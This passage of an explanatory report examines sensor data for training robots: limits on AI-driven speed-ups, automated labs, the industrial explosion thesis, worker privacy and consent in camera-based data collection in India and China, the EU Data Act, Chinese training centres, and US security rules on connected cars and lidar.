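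The other weakness is that the slow part can sometimes be sped up. In 2020, companies took a COVID-19 vaccine from genetic sequence to authorisation in under a year, partly because governments paid them to run stages in parallel. The virus was also spreading so widely that trials produced results quickly. Neither money nor AI could speed up trials that much for a disease that develops over twenty years, unless researchers found an early measurement that reliably predicted the outcome.

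### Automated laboratories

*An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Software proposed recipes for compounds that other programs had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument measured the product. When a recipe failed, the software used the result to choose another. The team originally reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

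Such a laboratory also produces data. Like a robot's log, its records include each action and its result, and they keep the failed attempts that scientists rarely publish. A model trained on these records could learn which recipes to avoid.

But more measurements do not always produce more knowledge. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. It argued that the automated analysis had misread many of the X-ray patterns, and that most of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The lab had collected its data quickly, but experts were still needed to interpret it.

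Automated laboratories raise d because they add bench work to the part of a project that AI can speed up. But k is much smaller for bench work than for design or analysis, since powder still has to sit in a furnace for hours and cells still need days to grow. Running a hundred furnaces side by side gives a hundred results in the time of one, but this helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. In the drug example, automation that made bench work five times faster would raise the overall speed-up from 1.2 to 1.4.

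For new materials, the longest delays often come after the laboratory work. The US government's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) put the time from initial research to first use at about 10 to 20 years. Engineers must find out how a new alloy ages, manufacturers must learn to produce it by the tonne, and regulators may have to certify it. Saving a year in the laboratory would help, but it would not shorten the whole process much.

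### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought think the physical economy could still grow extremely fast. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they argue could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. They estimate that these could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. In the third, much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

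The argument depends on compounding. An economy that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, whereas one that grows by 3% a year takes over 23 years to double. Limits on how fast individual projects can go do not refute the argument, because a society with a thousand times as many factories can run a thousand times as many projects at once.

The second stage requires robots that can do nearly all physical work, so a shortage of robot data could delay it. But the first stage might relieve that shortage. An AI system that guides a mechanic or a builder through a job needs egocentric video, recorded from the worker's point of view, and this video could also train robots. If a million workers each recorded six hours a day, they would reach 876 million hours, or Goldberg's 100,000 years, in less than five months. Even if only 30% of the footage were usable, collecting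 that many usable hours would take about 16 months. Second-stage robots would then add their own logs, as in Goldberg's data flywheel.

This makes sensor data a more plausible limit on when an industrial explosion starts than on how fast it proceeds. Other limits would probably matter more once it was under way. The formula applies here too, because a factory can copy itself each year only if every input keeps up, including copper, electricity, land and permits. If robots built the walls in a week but the power connection took three years, the factory would take three years. Davidson and Hadshar's annual doubling therefore requires governments, or AI systems acting with their consent, to remove delays that have little to do with robots.

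The acceleration of AI research in 2026 partly tests such arguments. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, and that a shortage of compute did not prevent this. This rules out the strongest versions of the view that one slow input holds back everything else. By the formula, the whole can go twice as fast only if AI is speeding up at least half of the work.

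Davidson accepts that compute could become the limit later. Suppose AI speeds up 60% of the research process sixfold. Progress then doubles, but it can never exceed 2.5 times the old speed because the other 40% takes as long as before. So progress can double just before it reaches its limit. The evidence is also weaker for factories than for software, because an AI laboratory can try thousands of changes to a program in the time it takes to lay one concrete foundation.

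## What protects the people whom sensors record?

Robot developers now get most of their recordings from people, so much of their data captures workers' hands and voices and other people's kitchens. Privacy law in many countries restricts such recording, but the protection people actually get depends heavily on where the camera is and whether anyone enforces the rules.

### A camera in a garment factory

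In March and April 2026, workers at two garment factories near Delhi wore head cameras from the startup Egolab.AI. The news site openDemocracy interviewed 20 of them for a report that The Wire republished as *Told to train AI models Indian workers fought back*. Human resources staff at one factory said the cameras would show clients the quality of the work and bring in more orders. Other staff said the cameras were for measuring output or training future workers. Some tailors suspected the cameras had to do with AI, so they opened them and put the memory cards in their phones. They found three-minute clips of their hands, with audio of everything they had said.

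In its pitch to factory owners, Egolab promised that workers "opt in voluntarily" and can withdraw at any time. But the workers said supervisors kept telling them to put the cameras back on. In exchange for the footage, Egolab offered factories free reports on how their staff spent the day, and the workers got a carton of mango drink. A sample report attributed 51% of idle time to socialising and singled out the wearer of camera 2.

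In Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, Egolab's head of business operations said, when asked, that the company had obtained consent "in our own way", and didn't elaborate. Egolab claimed that Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI use such data. In March, Build AI, the American company behind *Egocentric-100K*, bought Egolab for what one founder called "seven figures".

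### Pay and consent elsewhere

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons for $90 a month at Texworth, another Indian factory. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), Kirubakaran describes being handed a camera for the third time without an explanation. A *Guardian* investigation found that factories received money for the recordings while workers reported no extra pay, according to GoodElectronics' summary, *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*.

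People who sign up to record do better, since they are paid. *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (Devadasan, 2026) describes a 25-year-old in Chennai who earns about 250 rupees ($3) an hour filming housework for the data company Objectways. Kirubakaran works about nine hours a day, six days a week, for less than 40 cents an hour. The San Francisco staffing company Instawork also pays market vendors in Bengaluru to wear head cameras, according to *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026).

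In China, too, some people knowingly take recording jobs, and others record because their employer has made a deal. Hu (2026), in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, reports that companies hire stay-at-home mothers and factory workers to demonstrate chores and other tasks. Local governments have set up dozens of robot training centres. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes one where hundreds of young employees spend their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. Data suppliers also pay factories to have workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors. In a Rest of World report republished by Scroll, a supplier in Dongguan says some factory owners hesitate because the equipment might slow production. The supplier tells them that the trained robots will one day work in their factories.

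The American programmes that journalists have described mostly pay people who choose to take part. Figure, a humanoid robot company, pays people to record everyday tasks. Memories.ai's gig-work platform collected over a million hours of footage in its first month of testing, Shao reports, and the company wants ten million by March 2027. The company says it can't name the AI labs that buy its footage because of confidentiality agreements, so contributors may never learn which labs train on their recordings.

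### The worker's permission

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs one of six lawful bases to handle information about an identifiable person. The two most plausible bases for filming employees to train someone else's robots are consent and "legitimate interests".

Consent must be specific, informed and freely given. European regulators doubt that employees can usually give it freely, because refusing an employer may have consequences. To rely on legitimate interests instead, a company must have a lawful purpose and show that the recording is necessary for it and that the workers' interests don't outweigh its own. A factory that sells footage to a robot company would struggle to show that recording its workers is necessary, because the robot company could hire people willing to be recorded.

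Illinois treats employment differently. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a written release before a company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of hand or face geometry, but an employer can make signing the release a condition of the job. The act is powerful because individuals can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A company that scanned 10,000 people without releases would risk $10 million to $50 million, compared with the $22 million that Build AI says it has raised in total.

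It is unclear whether the Illinois act covers software that tracks points on a hand. The act mentions hand geometry, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that it does not cover face scans that cannot identify anyone. Ordinary video of someone sewing may therefore need no release.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires free and informed consent, with an exception for some employment purposes, such as protecting trade secrets. Many Indian employment contracts authorise the employer to monitor staff. *Why Employment Surveillance Clauses Are Void, Not Just Risky, Under DPDP Regime* (Saruparia and Kachhawaha, 2026) argues that the act makes such clauses void. The same reasoning could apply to a clause about head cameras.

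None of this helped the tailors, because the main duties in India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act had not taken effect. They become enforceable in May 2027, according to the Indian government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*. Egolab nevertheless told factories that its recording complied with the act.

Enforcement could take longer still. The act assigns it to a Data Protection Board, and in May 2026 the government invited applications for a chair and four members. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reports that the government had not finalised the appointments by 14 November. That day, it invited companies to register as consent managers, through which people will be able to control their consent (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). Their applications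 go to the board, but *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the board has no named members to assess them.

China's Personal Information Protection Law lets an employer process some data without consent when it needs the data to manage its staff. An employer that sold footage of its tailors to a robot company would probably need their consent, because the sale is hard to describe as staff management. In 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) under the law, partly for collecting too much data about passengers, including their faces.

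| Law | Consent from employees | Maximum penalty for unlawful recording | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | rarely valid | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | in force since 2018 |
| Illinois biometric act | valid even as a condition of the job | $5,000 per person, through lawsuits | in force since 2008 |
| India's data protection act | valid if free and informed | 500 million rupees (about $5 million) | main duties start in May 2027 |
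| China's personal information law | valid if voluntary and informed | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover | in force since 2021 |

### Other people in view

A head camera also films people who never agreed to take part. Pronto, an Indian app for hiring household help, has recorded its workers inside customers' homes. It handles over 25,000 orders a day and has told investors that it is testing training data with "leading physical AI labs", according to Business Standard (2026). A recording of one cleaning job might show a child, a medicine packet and a bank letter.

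SFLC.in, an Indian legal group, argues in *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI* that a customer who agrees to filming as protection against theft has not agreed to the footage being used to train AI. Customers can reportedly opt out, but the group says it is unclear whether the workers can. India's technology ministry is examining Pronto's practices, according to the Human Rights Research Center. OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the ministry is also looking into Human Archive, which puts camera headsets on gig workers.

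The GDPR exempts purely personal recording, so a family can film a birthday party without a lawful basis. Someone who films the party to sell the footage loses the exemption and needs a lawful basis for every recognisable guest. In France, recording people in a private place without their consent can also lead to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine, according to *Smart glasses*, guidance from CNIL, the French privacy regulator.

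### The employer and the buyer

An employer's permission mainly concerns property and confidentiality. Owners decide who may bring a camera into a factory, and they may refuse because a rival could learn from the footage. According to the workers, Egolab needed only the factory's permission at Pearl Global, the larger of the two garment companies.

Under the GDPR, an AI developer that receives identifiable footage needs its own lawful basis for using it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that people can generally find out which specific companies received their data. In China, a seller of personal data must name the recipient and get separate consent for the transfer. A seller that keeps its customer list secret, as Memories.ai does, would find it hard to comply with either disclosure rule if the footage identifies people. In Illinois, a company may not sell covered biometric data at all.

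### Enforcement over cars and smart glasses

In January 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, accused General Motors of using a misleading sign-up process for its Smart Driver feature and then selling data on drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour without their consent. The recipients included consumer reporting agencies, which supplied the data to insurers.

The FTC made its order final on 14 January 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC finalizes GM OnStar order over geolocation data practices*. The order, which is still in force, bars GM from disclosing the data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, until January 2031. It also requires GM to get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing their data, with limited exceptions.

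Under that ban, drivers can still send their own data directly to an insurer in return for a discount, according to an FTC letter. The ban also does not cover AI developers, so GM could share driving data with one if drivers agreed. The order therefore changes how GM must ask for consent, but GM's cars can still record anyone who gives it.

European action on smart glasses has not yet gone as far. On 10 September 2026, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published a 53-page report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, based partly on taking a pair apart. The warning light is often too dim for bystanders to notice, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026). The commissioner concluded that wearers generally may not record anyone outside their close family and friends. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules*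 (2026) reports that the commissioner also believes Meta will usually lack a legal basis for training AI on such recordings.

The report is a legal assessment, not a ban. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's regulator would normally lead any GDPR case against it. The French regulator has also begun examining whether smart glasses comply with the law. GDPR Local's *Smart Glasses and GDPR* reports that lawyers in the United States have filed a complaint alleging that Meta marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy" while sending recordings to reviewers in Kenya.

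### Blurring faces

Egolab said it blurred faces and muted voices in the data it passed on. The tailors heard their own voices on the memory cards, but this doesn't disprove the claim, because the company could have edited the clips later. Trilegal's *Why Pronto’s physical AI training pilot is drawing scrutiny* (2026) notes that genuinely anonymous footage may fall outside India's act, so editing can have a large legal effect.

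Robot developers lose little by blurring faces. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in a large collection of photographs and found that training models on it reduced their accuracy at recognising objects by about one percentage point at most. The faces of people nearby are even less useful for teaching a robot to sew.

The movement data that a robot needs can also identify people. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair et al., 2023) identified individual players from among more than 55,000 with 94% accuracy, using 100 seconds of movement. The researchers had earlier recordings of the same players for comparison, which a buyer of factory footage would usually lack. Sewing movements may also be less distinctive than those made while playing a game.

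The collector may not need such a technique to identify the people wearing its cameras. Scroll reports that staff at Pearl Global wrote down each camera's serial number next to the worker's ID. Anyone with that list can identify the wearers, even if software has blurred every face. Blurring therefore protects a colleague in the background much better than the person wearing the camera. The EU's highest court accepted in 2025 that coded data can be personal for a company that holds the key and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to get it.

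### Withdrawing consent after training

The GDPR and the Indian and Chinese laws all let people withdraw consent, but withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. The company has to stop using the recording and usually has to delete it. Removing the recording's effect from a trained model is much harder, because training spreads each recording's influence across the model's parameters. The surest method is to retrain the model without that recording.

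No developer is likely to do this for one person. One worker's recordings make up about one part in 14,000 of *Egocentric-100K*. A developer could more realistically leave them out when it trains its next model. Build AI has also put the collection online and cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Regulators can demand more than a single worker can. In 2023 the FTC required Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos that its staff had viewed unlawfully, and to pay $5.8 million. European regulators said in 2024 that they could, in some cases, order a company to erase a model trained on unlawful data. Compared with a worker's request, the risk of losing an expensive model gives developers a much stronger reason to check where footage came from.

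Deleting a worker's recordings, even completely, would address only part of what workers object to. Sonu Kumar, a tailor at Pearl Global, told openDemocracy that he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot. The robot would learn to sew just as well without his few hours of recordings. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research group in Bengaluru, argues for collective rights over such data because its use affects workers as a group.

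The tailors had some success acting together. They removed the cameras or switched them off, and a manager said that no worker wore one for all eight hours. The recording ended at both factories after two weeks, during which workers at Pearl Global also stopped work over pay. Nobody announced why it ended, so the workers' resistance is only a likely explanation.

### Less recording, or recording elsewhere?

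Privacy rules have not stopped recording from growing. Developers went from recording hundreds of hours to millions while the European, Illinois and Chinese laws were in force. Much of the new recording is in India, where the main legal duties have not yet taken effect, and American companies run a good deal of it. TechEDT's *Human Archive bets on India’s gig economy* reports that one company, Human Archive, has more than 1,000 active headsets. eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* (2026) reports that this kind of recording had not appeared in Singapore by July 2026.

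This is weak evidence that strict rules push recording abroad, because lower wages abroad would have the same effect. NPR attributes India's appeal to its large population, relatively low pay and openness to new technology. A better test will come in May 2027, when India's rules tighten while its wages stay roughly the same. If collectors then leave for countries with weaker laws, the rules probably matter a lot. If they stay and start asking for consent, cheap labour was probably the main attraction.

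Paying willing people would probably not reduce the amount of footage much. Scroll cites an estimate that robotics labs will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion on 100 million to 1 billion hours of footage. The low figures work out to $15 an hour and the high figures to $50, so Objectways' $3 hourly wage would be at most a fifth of the price. If workers could refuse, more of the money would go to them, and developers could still afford many hours of footage.

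Buying consent from everyone in view is harder. Collectors can avoid bystanders by recording in controlled places. Objectways has fitted out a floor of its offices as a three-bedroom house, and Instawork's project also uses private Airbnbs in Bengaluru. Strict enforcement might therefore reduce the variety of developers' data more than the number of hours, which matters because robots benefit from data recorded in many different places.

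Developers also can't move all their recording to the cheapest country. Many Indian families eat from stainless steel plates, and a robot that learned to grip those might crush an American family's ceramic ones, so Objectways also pays Americans to film their own housework.

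## How do governments widen access to sensor data?

Privacy law restricts recording, but governments also try to increase the supply of sensor data. The European Union gives people who use a machine a right to the data it generates. China supports centres where people record data for robots. In the United States, companies mostly decide for themselves what to share.

### One robot arm under the EU Data Act

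The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers "connected products", which record data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it. These include industrial machinery as well as the smartwatches and cars mentioned in the European Commission's *EU Data Act gives users control over data from connected devices* (2025).

Suppose a bakery buys a robot arm to pack biscuits, and the arm sends its joint positions, motor temperatures and faults to the manufacturer's servers. A robot developer would value these logs as a source of action labels. The bakery counts as the "user", and would even if it rented the arm. If it asks for the data, the manufacturer must supply it free of charge, in a machine-readable format, at the same quality the manufacturer gets and, where feasible, continuously and in real time.

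The law firm Wilson Sonsini's guide *EU Data Act September 2026 Deadline* (2026) explains that manufacturers must design products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily get the data by default.

The bakery can also tell the manufacturer to send the data to a third party, such as a startup that trains robot models. The startup may use the data only for purposes the two have agreed on, so their contract would have to include AI training. The GDPR also applies if the recordings show identifiable bakers.

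The Act bars "gatekeepers" from using this route. These are very large platform companies that the EU has designated under a separate competition law, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper may not pay the bakery to request the data, and the startup may not pass the data to a gatekeeper. Amazon could still request data from robot arms in its own warehouses, because it is the user of those arms.

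| Who wants the arm's data | Can they get it under the Act? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery | yes, free of charge | no use for a competing product |
| A small AI developer or non-profit laboratory | yes, if the bakery asks | pays at most the cost of supplying it |
| A larger AI developer | yes, if the bakery asks | pays a reasonable fee, which may include a margin |
| A rival arm maker | yes, if the bakery asks | no use for a competing product |
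| A gatekeeper | no | – |
| The arm's manufacturer | usually has it already | needs a contract with the bakery to use non-personal data |

The rule in the last row gives the bakery some bargaining power. The manufacturer cannot train its own models on the arm's non-personal data, or sell that data to an AI developer, unless its contract with the bakery allows this. The bakery could ask for a discount in exchange for permission, or could itself sell the data.

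### Trade secrets and competing products

The manufacturer may worry that the logs will reveal how its controller works, but it cannot refuse a request just because the data contains trade secrets. It must first identify the secrets and try to agree on safeguards with the recipient, such as a confidentiality agreement. If they cannot agree, or the recipient breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold the data identified as trade secrets. If safeguards are in place, it may refuse only in exceptional cases, by showing that disclosure is still highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. The manufacturer must report any decision to withhold or refuse data to a national authority, and the bakery can challenge the decision there or in court.

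The Data Act's ban on using shared data to build competing products is a bigger obstacle for robot developers. Lawmakers included it so that manufacturers would still have a reason to invest in new machines. Customers can take a copy of a robot's logs, but a rival cannot use that copy to build a similar arm and start its own version of Goldberg's data flywheel.

Two products compete if they are in the same market. A humanoid that packs biscuits might compete with the arm, but a surgical robot would not. The Act allows companies to build new services from the data, so a developer that sells only software has more freedom than one that builds robots. It is less clear what happens if that software later runs on a rival's arm. The manufacturer can demand that anyone who breaks the ban delete the data and, in serious cases, stop selling goods or services based on it, which could include a trained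 model.

### Has anyone trained a robot this way?

No AI developer seems to have announced obtaining training data through the Act. This is weak evidence that none has, because developers have little reason to publicise their sources and the design duty is less than three months old. But several features of the Act make it a poor source of robot data.

The Act's most important limit is that it covers only data the manufacturer can readily obtain. If the arm measures its joints 300 times a second but sends out one average a minute, the bakery has a right only to the averages. The Act does not require manufacturers to store more. It also excludes results that proprietary software computes from the raw readings, such as an estimate that combines readings from several sensors.

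How often a car sends data can limit what the data is useful for. In Messe Frankfurt's *CLEPA on the Data Act*, Frank Schlehuber of the European car suppliers' association CLEPA describes a study of what carmakers offer. One sends data every few seconds, while another sends it once a day or after the driver has parked. Either may be enough to predict when a battery will fail, but both are too infrequent to teach a model to steer, since even the simple robot system built by Zhao and colleagues recorded data 50 times a second.

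The Act also exempts products made by most small companies, which would include many robotics startups. A developer has to find and persuade each user separately, so if 1,000 robot arms belonged to 200 factories, the developer would need 200 agreements and might then have to negotiate safeguards with each manufacturer.

The Data Act is therefore more likely to increase the number of companies that can repair or monitor existing machines than the number that can train general robot models. It would most help a developer that wants to improve one type of machine, already works with that machine's users and does not sell a competing machine.

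### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, has not altered these rules so far. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the part on AI, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. The part on data is still a proposal. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027, after which the two sides will negotiate.

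The proposal could make machine data harder to get. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would give manufacturers another ground for withholding trade secrets: a high risk that the secrets would reach companies in countries with weaker legal protection, including countries that have good laws but do not enforce them. If the bakery's startup had a parent company in such a country, the manufacturer might be able to refuse without showing that serious economic damage was likely. A draft opinion in the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) would keep refusal as a last resort, after companies have tried safeguards.

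The proposal could make recordings of people, such as footage of the bakers, easier to use for training, while making the logs of the arm beside them harder to obtain. Cornelißen explains that member states want the GDPR to state explicitly that companies may develop AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed. Rudl notes that people would keep a right to object.

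### China's training centres

The EU has rules for sharing machine data but no programme for producing it (*China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The European Commission promised "data labs" in November 2025 and had not set them up ten months later. The closest European equivalent to a Chinese training centre belongs to a company, NEURA Robotics, which plans ten "gyms" in Europe, the United States and China.

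China had more than 70 robot training centres in 18 provincial-level regions by the end of June 2026, and another 46 were planned or under construction, according to Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says*. Some operators there steer robots through tasks such as scanning parcels, while others wear motion-capture suits and fold laundry. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) describes a national plan from June that requires each provincial-level region to choose at least 20 priority settings for training robots in real workplaces. That would be at least 620 settings across mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions.

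A centre in Wuhan has 40 trainers and more than 3,000 square metres of mock factories, shops, offices, homes and laboratories. People's Daily's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the centre produces more than 20,000 "pieces of usable data" a day, or about 500 per trainer. In an eight-hour shift, a trainer would have less than a minute for each piece, so a "piece" is probably a recording of one short action.

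Hours are easier to compare with other collections. 凤凰网 gives a minimum of three valid hours a day for a full-time collector in a large Chinese city. If each trainer delivers that much, the centre records about 120 hours a day and the average piece lasts about 22 seconds. Seventy centres of that size, working 250 days a year, would record 2.1 million hours a year. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, estimates that robot foundation models need roughly 10 million hours of real data, which these centres would take nearly five years to record.

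People's Daily does not give the centre's budget, but wages are probably a small part of it. Paying 40 trainers 250 yuan each costs 10,000 yuan a day, or half a yuan (7 US cents) per piece. Forty humanoids at 300,000 yuan each would cost 12 million yuan, or almost five years of the trainers' wages.

A shared centre can increase the number of developers mainly because it spares them these equipment costs. Zhang Haiwei, the founder of a Hangzhou robot company, told Xinhua that the training data for a single application could previously cost a company tens of millions of yuan, or several million dollars. Companies that move into Hangzhou's national pilot base can get what they need there. 凤凰网 reports that small startups without such help mostly buy cheap crowdsourced recordings, and university students often build their own small collection systems. Access through a centre is still narrower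 than a public download, and foreign developers may also face China's limits on sending data abroad.

### Shared standards

Recordings from different centres are more useful if developers can combine them. In early September 2026, seven companies asked China's National Data Administration for common standards and public data infrastructure. Ten days later, the agency announced it would develop standards for embodied data. More than 40 organisations had already drafted an industry standard for the quality of such datasets, and that standard was due to take effect on 1 November.

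A good standard would prevent the confusion over action labels that arose in Open X-Embodiment. It could also make quality easier to check. 凤凰网 reports that one Chinese collection company attaches a "data identity card" to each recording, showing how staff collected and inspected it. The same article describes middlemen who repackage and resell poor recordings, which would be harder if every recording had such a card. Developers would still need some recordings from their own robot, because a standard cannot make two robots the same size.

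### Are the centres recording the right things?

The centres can be criticised for being too similar. About 86% have facilities for industrial manufacturing, and logistics and materials handling make up nearly 40% of the industrial training scenarios that centres have disclosed. If variety matters as much as Shi and colleagues found, seventy centres where people sort similar parts might produce many hours of data but improve the AI trained on it relatively little.

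Another worry is that developers might not use the recordings. The report behind Yicai Global's figures, which the China Academy co-wrote, warns that building centres is only the first step and that they must then serve the industry as data hubs. *China’s data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* adds that a training centre produces hours of data but doesn't produce paying customers, and cites a survey in which only 23% of Chinese enterprises were satisfied with the robots on offer.

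Supporters can reply that factories are the right place to start. People in the industry told 凤凰网 that robots will become profitable in factories first, because factories have controlled surroundings and well-defined tasks, and customers can calculate when a robot will pay for itself. They expect general-purpose household humanoids to take at least another 10 to 20 years. Some centres also try to find users for the robots. Guangdong's centre brings robot makers together with manufacturers, healthcare providers and energy companies, and gives developers access to real workplaces.

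This is a good defence of the centres as a way to automate factories. It is less convincing if the aim is a robot that can work anywhere, although the 620 real settings would help if they differ enough from one another. The second worry is harder to dismiss, because the number of pieces recorded does not show how many developers trained on them or whether their robots improved.

### Companies that give data away

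American companies hold most of the large US collections, and each decides what to release. NVIDIA opened a tenth of its Human-1M collection and Build AI put *Egocentric-100K* online, while Generalist keeps its recordings private. Google DeepMind worked with more than 20 institutions on Open X-Embodiment, according to ITBear's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了*, a Chinese technology news report.

Companies have more reason to release data if they earn money from something else. NVIDIA sells the chips that developers use to train robot models, so it benefits when more developers can start training them. AgiBot, which sells robots, has opened its *AGIBOT WORLD 2026* dataset. ITBear also describes an alliance of three Chinese companies, Riemann Dynamics, Lightwheel and Noitom Robotics, that plans to publish shared standards. Riemann aims to have collected a million hours of data by the end of 2026,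 but the companies have promised to open only part of the alliance's training data.

The weakness of voluntary release as policy is that a company can keep its best recordings and stop publishing whenever it likes. But it may currently do more than the Data Act or the training centres to increase the number of developers who can train a robot model, because a university in Brazil can download the same files as a startup in California. NVIDIA's open recordings alone run to nearly five times the hours of video used in *EgoScale*. A small laboratory could collect the few dozen hours of closely matched recordings needed to finish training, though it might struggle to pay for the compute to train on the open data.

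## How do governments restrict sensors and sensor data for security?

The machine data that the EU wants customers to share could show a foreign intelligence service where people live, how a factory is laid out or what stands behind a military fence. Governments therefore also restrict sensors for security reasons. Some rules keep foreign devices out of a country or stop domestic devices from going abroad. Others stop recordings from leaving the country or limit who may take measurements. Officials wrote most of these rules to prevent espionage, sabotage or dependence on a rival, so they affect AI training largely as a side effect.

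### Chinese technology in American cars

A connected car carries cameras, a satellite receiver and a mobile data link, so it can record a street and send the recording anywhere. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Chinese and Russian technology in such cars in a rule titled *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The bureau argues that Chinese and Russian law could force a carmaker or supplier to hand over sensitive data or let a government control cars remotely.

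The connected vehicles rule covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, and the software that drives it. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains that the software ban took effect on 17 March 2026. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030 cars. Software from before March 2026 remains legal if no company under Chinese or Russian control alters it afterwards. That exception is of little use for a Chinese driving model, because its developer would want to keep retraining it.

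Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control face a broader ban. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, they may not sell connected cars containing these systems in the United States, even if every part comes from elsewhere. They also may not use self-driving cars to run commercial services there. The ban on services probably affects AI training most, because a robotaxi company can record every trip. Other companies may use a restricted car on public roads for fewer than 30 days a year, or for research off public roads, but these exemptions don't apply to companies under Chinese or Russian control.

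The rule also affects American carmakers. In June 2026, Ford was seeking permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

Congress may go further. In early December 2026, four lawmakers announced a deal on a bill to ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* reports that the ban would last at least 15 years and that the House would vote the following week, when the bill would need a two-thirds majority. Neither chamber had passed the bill by 4 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026).

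The sponsors of a proposed US ban on Chinese vehicles want to protect jobs as well as sensitive data. In *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, John Moolenaar calls Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices", while Debbie Dingell's statement is about subsidies, unfair trade and slave labour.

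Chinese carmakers can still collect driving data at home and in other export markets such as Europe, where Stumpf puts their share of car sales at 14.6% in September. They mainly lose recordings of American roads, the data they would need most if they wanted to sell self-driving cars in America.

### Chinese lidar

Many self-driving cars depend on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, but the connected-vehicle rule largely does not restrict it. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025), the definition of connectivity equipment excludes certain items that only support functions such as lidar. This exclusion is consistent with the rule's focus on parts that transmit data.

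Chinese companies control about 80% of the global lidar market, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Cosponsors the SAFE LiDAR Act*. The committee also cites a case in which Chinese-connected vehicles sent about 90% of their data packets to servers in China. That figure is weak evidence about lidar because it covers whole vehicles and does not show what the packets contained.

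The Pentagon lists Hesai, the largest of these companies that sells to American developers, as a Chinese military company. The listing blocks Pentagon contracts but doesn't stop American firms from buying Hesai's sensors. Its lidar is in American robotaxis and trucks, and NVIDIA's self-driving platform uses it, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon calls this Chinese firm a military company*.

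The U.S. Congress' proposed *SAFE LiDAR Act* (2025) would restrict lidar from "foreign adversaries", and the U.S. Senate's *Securing Infrastructure from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026) would deny federal transport contracts and grants to organisations that use certain foreign lidar. An amendment submitted in June to the House Rules Committee (2026) would bar federal bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from using such lidar and give them five years to replace existing systems.

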